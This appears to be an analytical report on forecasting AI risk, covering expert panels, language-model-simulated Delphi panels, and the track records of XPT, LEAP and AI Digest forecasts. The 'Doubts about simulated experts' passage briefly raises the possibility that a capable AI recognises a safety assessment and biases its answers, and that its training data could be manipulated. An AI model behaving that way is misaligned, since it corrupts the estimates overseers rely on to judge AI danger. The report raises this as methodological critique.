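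Without new safeguards, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical measures, it was still above 5% for all 24. The experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

These figures are hard to accept at face value. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. The implied chance is lower because the risks clearly overlap. An AI-enabled cyberattack, for example, could count under several headings. Even if the risks overlapped completely, the chance would be at least 10%.

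LEAP asked about a similar event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happens at all, apparently a 25% chance of happening by 2031, which together imply about a 16% chance by 2031. MIT's examples of catastrophe use the same financial threshold but set the death threshold at more than a million, so one would expect its panel to give a much lower probability than LEAP's.

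Two differences may explain why it didn't. MIT also counted harms that aren't measured in deaths or money, such as the collapse of democratic norms. And it reported averages, which a few high answers can raise, while LEAP reported medians. If such effects raised all 24 figures by similar amounts, MIT's ranking of the risks is more trustworthy than its probabilities.

### Which panels answered seed questions

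SaferAI gave its experts simple calibration exercises as practice, but the simulation weights every expert equally and uses no seed questions. The malware pilot averaged the answers without weighting them by performance. MIT's account of its study mentions no seed questions. LEAP members build a track record on the questions that resolve, but the ninth-wave figures are medians that weight every member equally.

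Seed questions look feasible for cybercrime. Organisers could ask about unpublished benchmark results or how many ransomware attacks police will record over the next few months. But an expert's answers would be weak evidence of whether they can judge from a model's puzzle score how much it would help a criminal gang.

### Language models as panellists

Because experts were scarce, SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate the effect of AI on the other eight kinds of attack. The model answered in the role of each of five cybersecurity specialists. To check its answers, the researchers also gave it the ransomware questions that the human experts had answered. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for how much AI raised the total risk was in some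 cases more than ten times the model's.

For two of the nine kinds of attack, the calculated risk was lower with current AI than without any, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder attackers. The rest of the difference may be an artefact of the distributions' shapes. The baselines had long tails of high values, which raise the average, while the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges. Replacing a lopsided distribution with a symmetrical one can lower the average even if nobody believes the risk has fallen.

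Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, propose a more complete replacement, in which language models play every role in a Delphi study, including the mediator who summarises answers between rounds. An organiser can rerun such a panel within hours when new evidence appears, whereas an ordinary three-round Delphi study takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz accept that nobody can check the estimates that matter, so they set tests that any reliable panel should pass.

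The first test measured calibration on checkable questions. The panel estimated one AI system's hidden score on a cybersecurity benchmark from the other systems' scores. Across three benchmarks, panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for an average of the other scores.

The panellists' ranges were much worse than their best guesses. The ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated intervals. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had seen. Forecasts about future AI also concern systems better than any the forecasters have seen, so the small average errors probably overstate how well the method would work for those forecasts.

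The second test was whether the estimates responded to evidence. When the researchers removed the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, the estimates correlated negatively with the true scores on two of the benchmarks. With full information, the correlation was above 0.9. Nearly all of the improvement came from the systems' names, so the panel was mostly using what it already knew about those systems. That is a legitimate use of evidence, but no one has such knowledge about a system that hasn't been built.

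The third test compared the models' estimates with people's. On the malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the more worried human group by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 17. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were higher than either group's. Because the two human groups disagreed, GPT-5.1's closeness to one of them is weak evidence that its estimates are accurate.

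Lorenz and Fritz also used language models to repeat a study of melting ice sheets in which 22 specialists had followed Cooke's protocol. For 2050 under strong warming, the models' median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level was about 65 mm, compared with 120 mm for the human experts. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The panels' estimates diverged more the further they extrapolated from known baselines.

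The simulated panellists' written reasons revealed a mistake in the ransomware study. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that a paying victim pays $550,000. The question was only about the amount a paying victim pays, but four of the five panellists on each language model started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median. Even if simulated panels can't replace experts, they could be a cheap way to find ambiguous questions before people answer them.

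Five simulated experts also vary much less than five people do. In the ransomware study, when one language model played different characters, their first answers were 2.4 points apart on average, and only 0.5 points apart after the characters saw the mediator's summary. When different language models played the same character, their answers were 4.8 points apart at first and still 4.4 points apart afterwards. A panel that runs on one language model may therefore look far more certain than it should. Organisers should include several language models and keep their first answers.

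### Doubts about simulated experts

Some participants in the 2026 workshop wanted to explore panels simulated by AI because few specialists understand both AI and a field such as biology. Others worried that the method was new and lacked empirical validation. Jackson and colleagues add that the judgments are circular, because the systems estimating the danger have the same design as the systems being assessed. A more capable system might recognise that it is in a safety assessment and give biased answers. Its estimates also reflect its training data, which someone could manipulate.

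Policymakers may trust a panel of people more than language models, even if the models forecast better. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining automated estimates with human oversight, but it is still unclear what to check the estimates against.

The most promising check Murray and colleagues describe is to test one part of a risk model at a time. In an uplift study, researchers set novices a hacking task, give only some of them access to an AI system, and compare the results. If an expert panel had estimated the effect beforehand, the study would show how far off the estimate was. They want to register predictions for such studies in advance. Ethical and practical limits rule out trials for the most serious steps, such as a state's attack on a defence ministry, and a trial can only measure AI systems that already exist.

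## How past forecasts about AI have turned out

The simplest way to check a panel's forecasts is to compare them with what happens. Most questions about advanced AI will stay open for years, but enough short-term ones have resolved to show how well specialists and skilled forecasters predicted recent progress.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were specialists in these subjects. The others were superforecasters, people with top records in earlier tournaments that mostly covered events no more than two years away.

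The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the first stages. Participants forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, where they debated the questions and forecast again. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another debate and another set of forecasts.

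*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage tournament. Its incentives rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so persuading someone of a wrong answer should not have earned a reward.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

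Participants who replied to the announcement blamed the format for some of this. One often waited more than a week for a response and had forgotten the details of the question by then. Another doubted that written comment threads could handle such complicated disagreements and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether forming teams by type had made both sides stubborn.

Of the experts, 51% dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes these risks unusually seriously, so the "median expert" may not be typical of specialists in general.

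### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to AI's results on three benchmarks and to a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

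| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these figures are the chances of a result at least that good, they show roughly where each result fell in the group's distribution. An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance above its upper end, so the experts' 80% intervals would have contained three of the four results, and the superforecasters' only one.

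How bad these forecasts were depends on how closely the four results are linked. If the results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But better language models probably raised all four scores. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Even on that generous assumption, the superforecasters look badly calibrated on AI, while the experts may only have been unlucky.

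General scepticism about technology can't explain the errors, because the same people expected too much of green technology. The median superforecaster thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert said $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

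Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

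Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. The median may have beaten the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat extrapolating the trend. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* noted in 2017 that AI performance in several fields improves along regular trends, and suggested that experts could use these trends in their predictions. Five years later, forecasters with months to think and money at stake apparently made too little use of them.

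Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with what participants believed about long-run risks.

### Forecasts about a year ahead

The same pattern appeared in some smaller contests. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran one from 2021 to 2023 on MATH and other benchmarks. According to Sarma and colleagues, the true scores fell far out in the upper tail of the forecasters' distributions. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated the scores most, while Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the crowd on Metaculus were the best calibrated. In the second year, machine-learning researchers became better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

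The most detailed evidence on intervals comes from a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The website AI Digest recruited them, mainly through social media and its newsletter. They were not typical, since half expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030. The table, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, also shows how many of the 80% intervals contained the outcome.

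| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; the human expert score is 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
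| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Across all questions, about 77% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, close to the 80% that people claimed. When finance executives gave 80% intervals for the stock market, only 36% contained the outcome. One possible reason for the difference is that giving an interval was optional, and the fewer than two in five respondents who did so on each question may have been those who understood probability best. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld outcome upwards after publication, so the 86% may refer to the old figure.

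However, the 906 intervals are forecasts of only seven outcomes. Most people's intervals for the same question contain the outcome or miss it together, so the 77% is about as informative as one forecaster's record on seven questions. The survey is good evidence that these people were not grossly overprecise about the coming year, but seven outcomes are too few to distinguish a true rate of 80% from one of 60%.

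The forecasters' reasons help explain some of the errors. On Cybench, some thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, and some didn't look at the trend. The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right overall because errors in opposite directions happened to cancel out. While the survey was open, OpenAI's new o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast before that was around 30% too low, and the median afterward was around 10% too high.

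The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers of its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for hacking, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The weapons rating could rise if AI could invent a truly new threat, or if it gave enough help to people with only basic training. Many argued that AI couldn't do the first, which seems to have been right, but the rating rose because of the second. When an event can happen in two ways, forecasters who consider only the harder one will give it too low a probability.

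### What LEAP's panel expected

LEAP's expert panel also underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2025, when the best score on FrontierMath was 19%, the median expert forecast 75% for the end of 2030. Only 23% of the experts gave a central forecast of at least 90%, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Todd reports that the score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so about three quarters of the panel gave central forecasts for 2030 that were too low.

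The panel forecast scores on a version of the benchmark that was later corrected. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a major update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of the late rise in scores may come from these corrections, because a system can't get full marks on a test whose answer key is partly wrong.

On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing in December 2025.

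A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers and 14% about two. A system that solves a fifth of such problems on average would get five or more right about one time in six, and when many systems take the test, the highest score is likely to be a lucky one. But luck can't explain the best score reached by the end of 2025, which Todd gives as 53%, or eight of the 15 problems.

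The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes with 80% success, soon looked too low. For the end of 2026, the experts' median was 3.4 hours and the public's was 3 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 3.5 hours for the superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left.

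A simple calculation would have done better than the experts' median, which implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months. On 2 April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. If that rate also held for tasks completed with 80% success, the horizon would be about 5.5 to 6.5 hours at the end of the year. Todd forecast 6 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9, and by October that forecast seemed on track.

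Some of the panel's misses were small. Most forecasters expected AI to assist 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the true figure as 5.7%. The standard deviation of the experts' pooled distribution for that year was 5.7 percentage points, so the outcome was well inside the range they thought plausible.

### Revenue

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue have been too low two years in a row. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) estimate that it was $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

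The companies themselves didn't foresee this. Reports to investors cited by Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI was planning for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and Anthropic for 4 times or less. Starting from roughly $21 billion and $9 billion, they would together reach at most about $82 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI, at just over $40 billion in August, was close to its plan. Nearly all of the surprise came from Anthropic, which had reached $65 billion. Part of that is due to accounting, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

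### A famous mathematics problem

The largest error was in mathematics. ESPAI's median date for AI solving a problem as famous as the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though the result has not yet been formally validated. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

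If the solution holds up, the date was off by nearly three decades, but it was only the median of a distribution. A researcher who named 2054 as the 50% date and thought the chance was the same every year would have given a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. That researcher should be surprised, but one 4% event doesn't prove bad calibration. LEAP's median expert did better, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, although a quarter of the experts gave less than 30%. Todd gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which will earn a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution holds up, where 1 is the worst possible score.

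Todd names former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as one of the few who predicted this. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### Too narrow or too slow

If forecasters were only overprecise, the truth should fall above their intervals about as often as below. On AI capabilities and revenue, nearly all of the large misses have been forecasts that were too low, which suggests bias. In a small example from LEAP, three of five outcomes fell within Todd's intervals and the other two fell far above them. LEAP usually asks for quartiles, and only half of outcomes should fall between the first and third. If Todd's intervals were quartile ranges, they were wide enough but too low.

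The two errors need different remedies. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 40% as the 80% interval for a benchmark score, and the score turns out to be 50%. Doubling the interval's width, to between 10% and 50%, would have just included the score, but half of the probability would still have been below 30%. Moving the interval up to between 35% and 55% would have included the score without making the interval any wider. But an organiser who moves every interval up by the size of past errors is assuming that the bias will last. If progress slows, the correction will make the forecasts worse.

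Out-of-date starting figures explain some of the bias. AI Digest gave its forecasters a combined revenue rate of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The true combined rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion, so even tripling the right figure would have given only $19 billion. LEAP's organisers likewise told their panel that AI assisted 2% of work hours, but the figure is 4.1% in a newer version of the source paper. Any figure for AI that is a few months old is likely to be too low, so these errors don't cancel out.

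Todd also expected progress to add points to a score, when it was closer to multiplying the score. On a steady exponential trend, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects it to go from 10% to 12% in the same amount of time will underestimate progress every time.

The median XPT forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's because individual errors partly cancelled out, but on AI most errors were in the same direction, so they could not cancel.

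Forecasters have begun to adjust their expectations of AI. In the spring of 2026, the superforecasters, who had underestimated progress most in 2022, predicted that AI would complete eight-hour tasks in 2028, two years earlier than LEAP's experts predicted. Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but judged in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they were close.

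Even the most bullish forecasters have moved their dates earlier. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave an earlier date for AI that could replace a company's human researchers. Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and the whole group now thinks it will probably come in 2027. Calibrated forecasters should not be able to guess which way their next revision will go, because anything they can foresee should already be in the forecast. A long run of revisions in one direction is therefore a sign of bias, and it can appear years before the question resolves.

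### Forecasts that held or were too fast

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. The AI Digest forecasters overestimated the public's concern about technology by a factor of three and the score on SWE-Bench Verified by 7 points.

Company leaders have tended to predict AI advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Three of the misses were predictions for 2025. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce, and Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's older claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The prediction marked as correct was that AI would win an olympiad gold medal.

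The Ledger selects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, and it counts a deadline missed by a few months the same as one missed by decades. Todd accounts for the length of the delay and reaches a more favorable result, estimating that what leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Events have also moved more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme, at 70% to 90% of its pace. Yet the scenario had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

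Forecasters have underestimated AI progress most on benchmarks and revenue, but they haven't underestimated its effect on the economy as a whole. Epoch AI suggests this is partly because benchmark tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike most real work. A panel that underestimated progress on FrontierMath could therefore still be right about the year when machines can do every occupation, or even predict it too early.

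### How much this record can prove

AI forecasts have had few independent tests. Forecasts of MATH, FrontierMath, the olympiad and the Millennium problems all depended on how quickly language models would learn to reason about mathematics, so four misses on them may reflect a single misjudgment of that speed.

Fast progress on these questions is also weaker evidence about AI in general than it seems, because of how the questions are chosen. People build benchmarks out of tasks that current AI fails, organisers prefer benchmarks with room to improve, and AI companies then work on those tasks. Most of the questions are also about the best result by any system, so a single breakthrough anywhere settles them, and no failure can lower the answer. Forecasters could have allowed for all this when they made their predictions.

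Scoring forecasts before their target dates is biased towards finding that they were too slow. A FrontierMath score of 94% in 2026 already proves that a forecast of 75% for 2030 was too low. If scores had stalled at 50%, nobody could have shown that the forecast was too high until the end of 2030. Similarly, ESPAI's forecast of 2054 could be shown to be too late at any time before then, but it can't be shown to be too early until 2054 has passed.

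Questions whose deadlines have passed are fairer evidence. All three of the XPT's benchmark forecasts were too low. Of the seven AI Digest medians, three were clearly too low (hacking, computer use and revenue), two were about right and two were too high. These results still suggest a bias towards low forecasts, but a milder one than the headline misses imply.

The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

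## Does calibration carry over to questions that cannot be checked?

By 2030 more of the XPT's questions will have answers, but nobody will know whether the participants were right about human extinction by 2100. A policymaker who wants to use such a forecast now has to judge it by how the same people did on other questions. This is the reasoning behind Cooke's seed questions. It assumes that skill at expressing uncertainty lasts, so that someone who gave calibrated intervals last year will do so again. It also assumes that the seed questions and the target question draw on the same skill, and that the experts have at least thought of the kind of event that will decide the target question's answer.

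When researchers held back some seed questions as a test, they found that skill carried over from one checkable question to another. But the same people had answered all of those questions at about the same time, and the questions came from one field. A question about extinction by 2100 differs from any seed question much more than those questions differed from each other.

### Whether skill lasts

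The best evidence that forecasting skill lasts comes from the Good Judgment Project. According to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), about 70% of superforecasters, roughly the top 2% of participants, were still in the top group a year later. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2% would have been. However, the project put superforecasters on teams together, which probably helped them stay ahead, and it ranked people by Brier scores, which don't measure calibration alone.

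Some of what made these people accurate would help with any question. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge and were more open-minded. They also had training and teammates, and they spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. Updating does not help someone who needs an estimate for 2100 today. A forecaster who revises every week as an election approaches can earn an excellent score without having forecast it well a year ahead.

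### Whether the same skill works on different subjects

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023) found that social scientists' forecasts were on average no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. The scientists did better when they had expertise in the subject and when they based their predictions on earlier data. So forecasting skill is partly specific to the subject. This supports the rule of choosing seed questions close to the target question, which is hard to follow when the target is a new kind of event.

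The largest study of calibration so far, published in *PNAS* in October 2026, shows how much calibration depends on the subject of the question. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues (preprint title *The knowability of the future*) collected about a million resolved questions from Metaculus and three prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A price of 70 cents for a $1 contract implies a 70% chance. Overall, events with a forecast of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, as Tabarrok (2026) summarizes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

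According to a Russian-language news report, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the forecasts were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, when most of the relevant information was still missing. They later became more accurate, mainly because participants got better at telling the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. This is encouraging because it means a crowd can be calibrated while it knows little.

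But the forecasts were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. Such errors can cancel out when the questions are pooled. Suppose a platform gives a 30% chance to each of 500 technology events and 500 election events. If 20% of the technology events and 40% of the election events happen, then 30% of all 1,000 happen and the platform looks perfectly calibrated, although it is wrong by ten percentage points on both subjects. An expert who does well on seed questions from mixed subjects could be similarly biased on questions about advanced AI.

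The markets' technology forecasts were also too high, whereas panels' forecasts of AI benchmarks and revenue were too low. One possible reason is that many market questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline, and deadlines are often missed. If so, "technology" is too broad a category for choosing seed questions, and an organiser who lowered every technology forecast to correct for the markets' bias would have made the benchmark forecasts worse.

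Bias can also depend on the time horizon. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 292 million trades on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, four factors explained 87.3% of the variation in calibration: how far away the event was, its subject, the combination of the two, and the size of the trades. If distance affects some subjects differently from others, a correction learnt from technology questions about next month may not suit technology questions about the next decade.

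The *PNAS* data cover ten years, so they include no forecast made more than ten years before its outcome. Most trading on these markets is also on other topics. According to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything*, sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, argues that calibration alone is a poor standard, since a market can be calibrated while giving every sports team a 50% chance. Forecasters can't use even this method for a long-range question such as AI takeover, which has no agreed base rate.

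### Near-term accuracy and views on long-run risk

The organisers of the XPT hoped to use forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions to help judge whose views on long-run risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' median estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

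Because of this null result, track records so far can't settle the argument between the worried and the unworried. The result doesn't show that the two camps are equally credible or that the truth lies halfway between them. It also doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions. Testing that would require scoring the long-run forecasts too, and those questions haven't been resolved yet.

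The test could also have missed a real link. An accuracy score based on 38 questions is partly luck, which weakens its correlation with risk estimates. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates were 0.3, and only 40% of the variation in scores reflected skill. The correlation in the data would then be about 0.3 × √0.4 = 0.19. The XPT's dropout rates imply that about 110 people finished, and with that many people a correlation of 0.19 reaches statistical significance only about half of the time. The most and least accurate groups also differed by only 0.18 standard deviations in accuracy, which made a link between skill and risk estimates harder to detect.

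The choice of resolved questions would matter even with a bigger sample. The experts' forecasts were closer on the four AI results, and the superforecasters' were closer on green hydrogen and carbon capture. An organiser who picked only AI questions as seeds would give more weight to the experts, who were also more worried about AI, while one who picked only climate technology would favour the superforecasters. Accuracy on AI questions may not carry over to AI risk, though they seem the obvious seeds for judging it. Predicting a benchmark score takes a sense of how fast the technology improves, and predicting extinction also takes a view on whether people could keep control of it.

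The weights matter more when the camps are further apart. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. A linear pool with equal weights gives 12.6%. If the sceptics' record earned them twice as much weight as the concerned group, the pool would still give 8.4%, and they would need about 27 times as much weight to bring it below 1%.

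The classical model often produces ratios larger than that from ten or so seed questions, so here it could give an answer near 0.1% or near 25%, depending on which camp was luckier on its seed questions. Equal weights at least avoid relying that heavily on an untested assumption.

### Forecasts ten and twenty-five years ahead

Few long-range forecasts can be scored. *How feasible is long range forecasting* quotes a review for the funder Open Philanthropy that looked for lessons in past long-range forecasting exercises (ten years or more) and found little of value. The forecasts were often too vague to judge, the information needed to check them was hard to find, and few included a degree of confidence. Open Philanthropy adds that a variable government agencies measure reliably at the time of a forecast may no longer be measured decades later.

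One small study avoided these problems. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely each country on a list was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verified test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Forecasters also judged the chance that national borders would change. By 2022 the answers were known, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024).

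Specialists forecast better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell as the forecast period lengthened, and it fell faster on borders, where expertise had given no advantage in the short run. This is the best available support for using seed questions on distant targets, because short-range tests on a subject gave some indication of accuracy on that subject much later.

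The study by Tetlock and colleagues is weak support for the claim that calibration carries over to questions that cannot be checked. They list small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale and too little time for the forecasters to think. They also chose questions that forecasters had a fair chance of answering well, about things that change slowly and for known reasons, and they required that between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years. Much of the forecasters' skill was in ranking cases, such as judging Pakistan more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear bomb. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no set of cases to rank because they are judging a single world.

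Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. So even after 25 years, a single event could have changed the conclusion.

They were interested in how people add up risk over time, too. If an event has probability *f* in each period and the periods are independent, its probability over *T* periods is

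1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

A 1% risk of nuclear war each year compounds to 63% over a century. Someone who adds the yearly figures gets 100%, and someone who averages them gets 1%. People tend to underestimate how fast risk builds up, which can make a bad forecaster look good. Suppose the true risk is 5% in every five-year period, or 23% over 25 years. A forecaster who hardly allows for the extra time might say 20% for the first five years and 22% for all 25. That forecaster will do badly at five years but look excellent at 25. Only scores at several horizons can reveal this error.

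The formula can also be used to check forecasts without knowing the outcome. LEAP's median forecasts of catastrophe under rapid AI progress (1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100) imply a yearly risk of roughly 0.2% until 2050 and half that afterwards. The panel evidently took the length of the period into account, but its answers could be consistent with each other and still be ten times too high or too low.

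### Ninety-five predictions about AI

Predictions of when AI would match humans go back decades, and some of their deadlines have passed. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 such predictions. They found that experts disagreed considerably and that the most common prediction put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Expert predictions also looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed.

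The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's data had no column for who was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model or an argument. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by who had made them.

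| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups' predictions clearly differ. People who work on general intelligence expect it soonest, perhaps because they know more or because optimists choose that work. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* finds the latter explanation plausible and adds that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. It judges AI predictions less reliable than many other kinds of prediction but still potentially informative.

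The collection offers little evidence about calibration, because a single date with no probability attached can be wrong but can't be over- or underconfident. It does give a reason to be suspicious of round horizons, such as the median of 20 years in ESPAI's 2023 answers. A forecast that stays 20 years away however much time passes comes from habit, though ESPAI's combined date has at least moved.

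### When the answer lies outside the experts' model

An expert can do well on seed questions and still be overconfident about the target question, because the target may depend on something the expert hasn't thought of. Suppose an expert's 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time when the world works as the expert assumes, and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If the expert's assumptions hold for all the seed questions, the expert will appear well calibrated. But if there is a one-in-four chance that they don't hold for the target question, the expert's interval for it has only an 80% chance of containing the truth (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50%).

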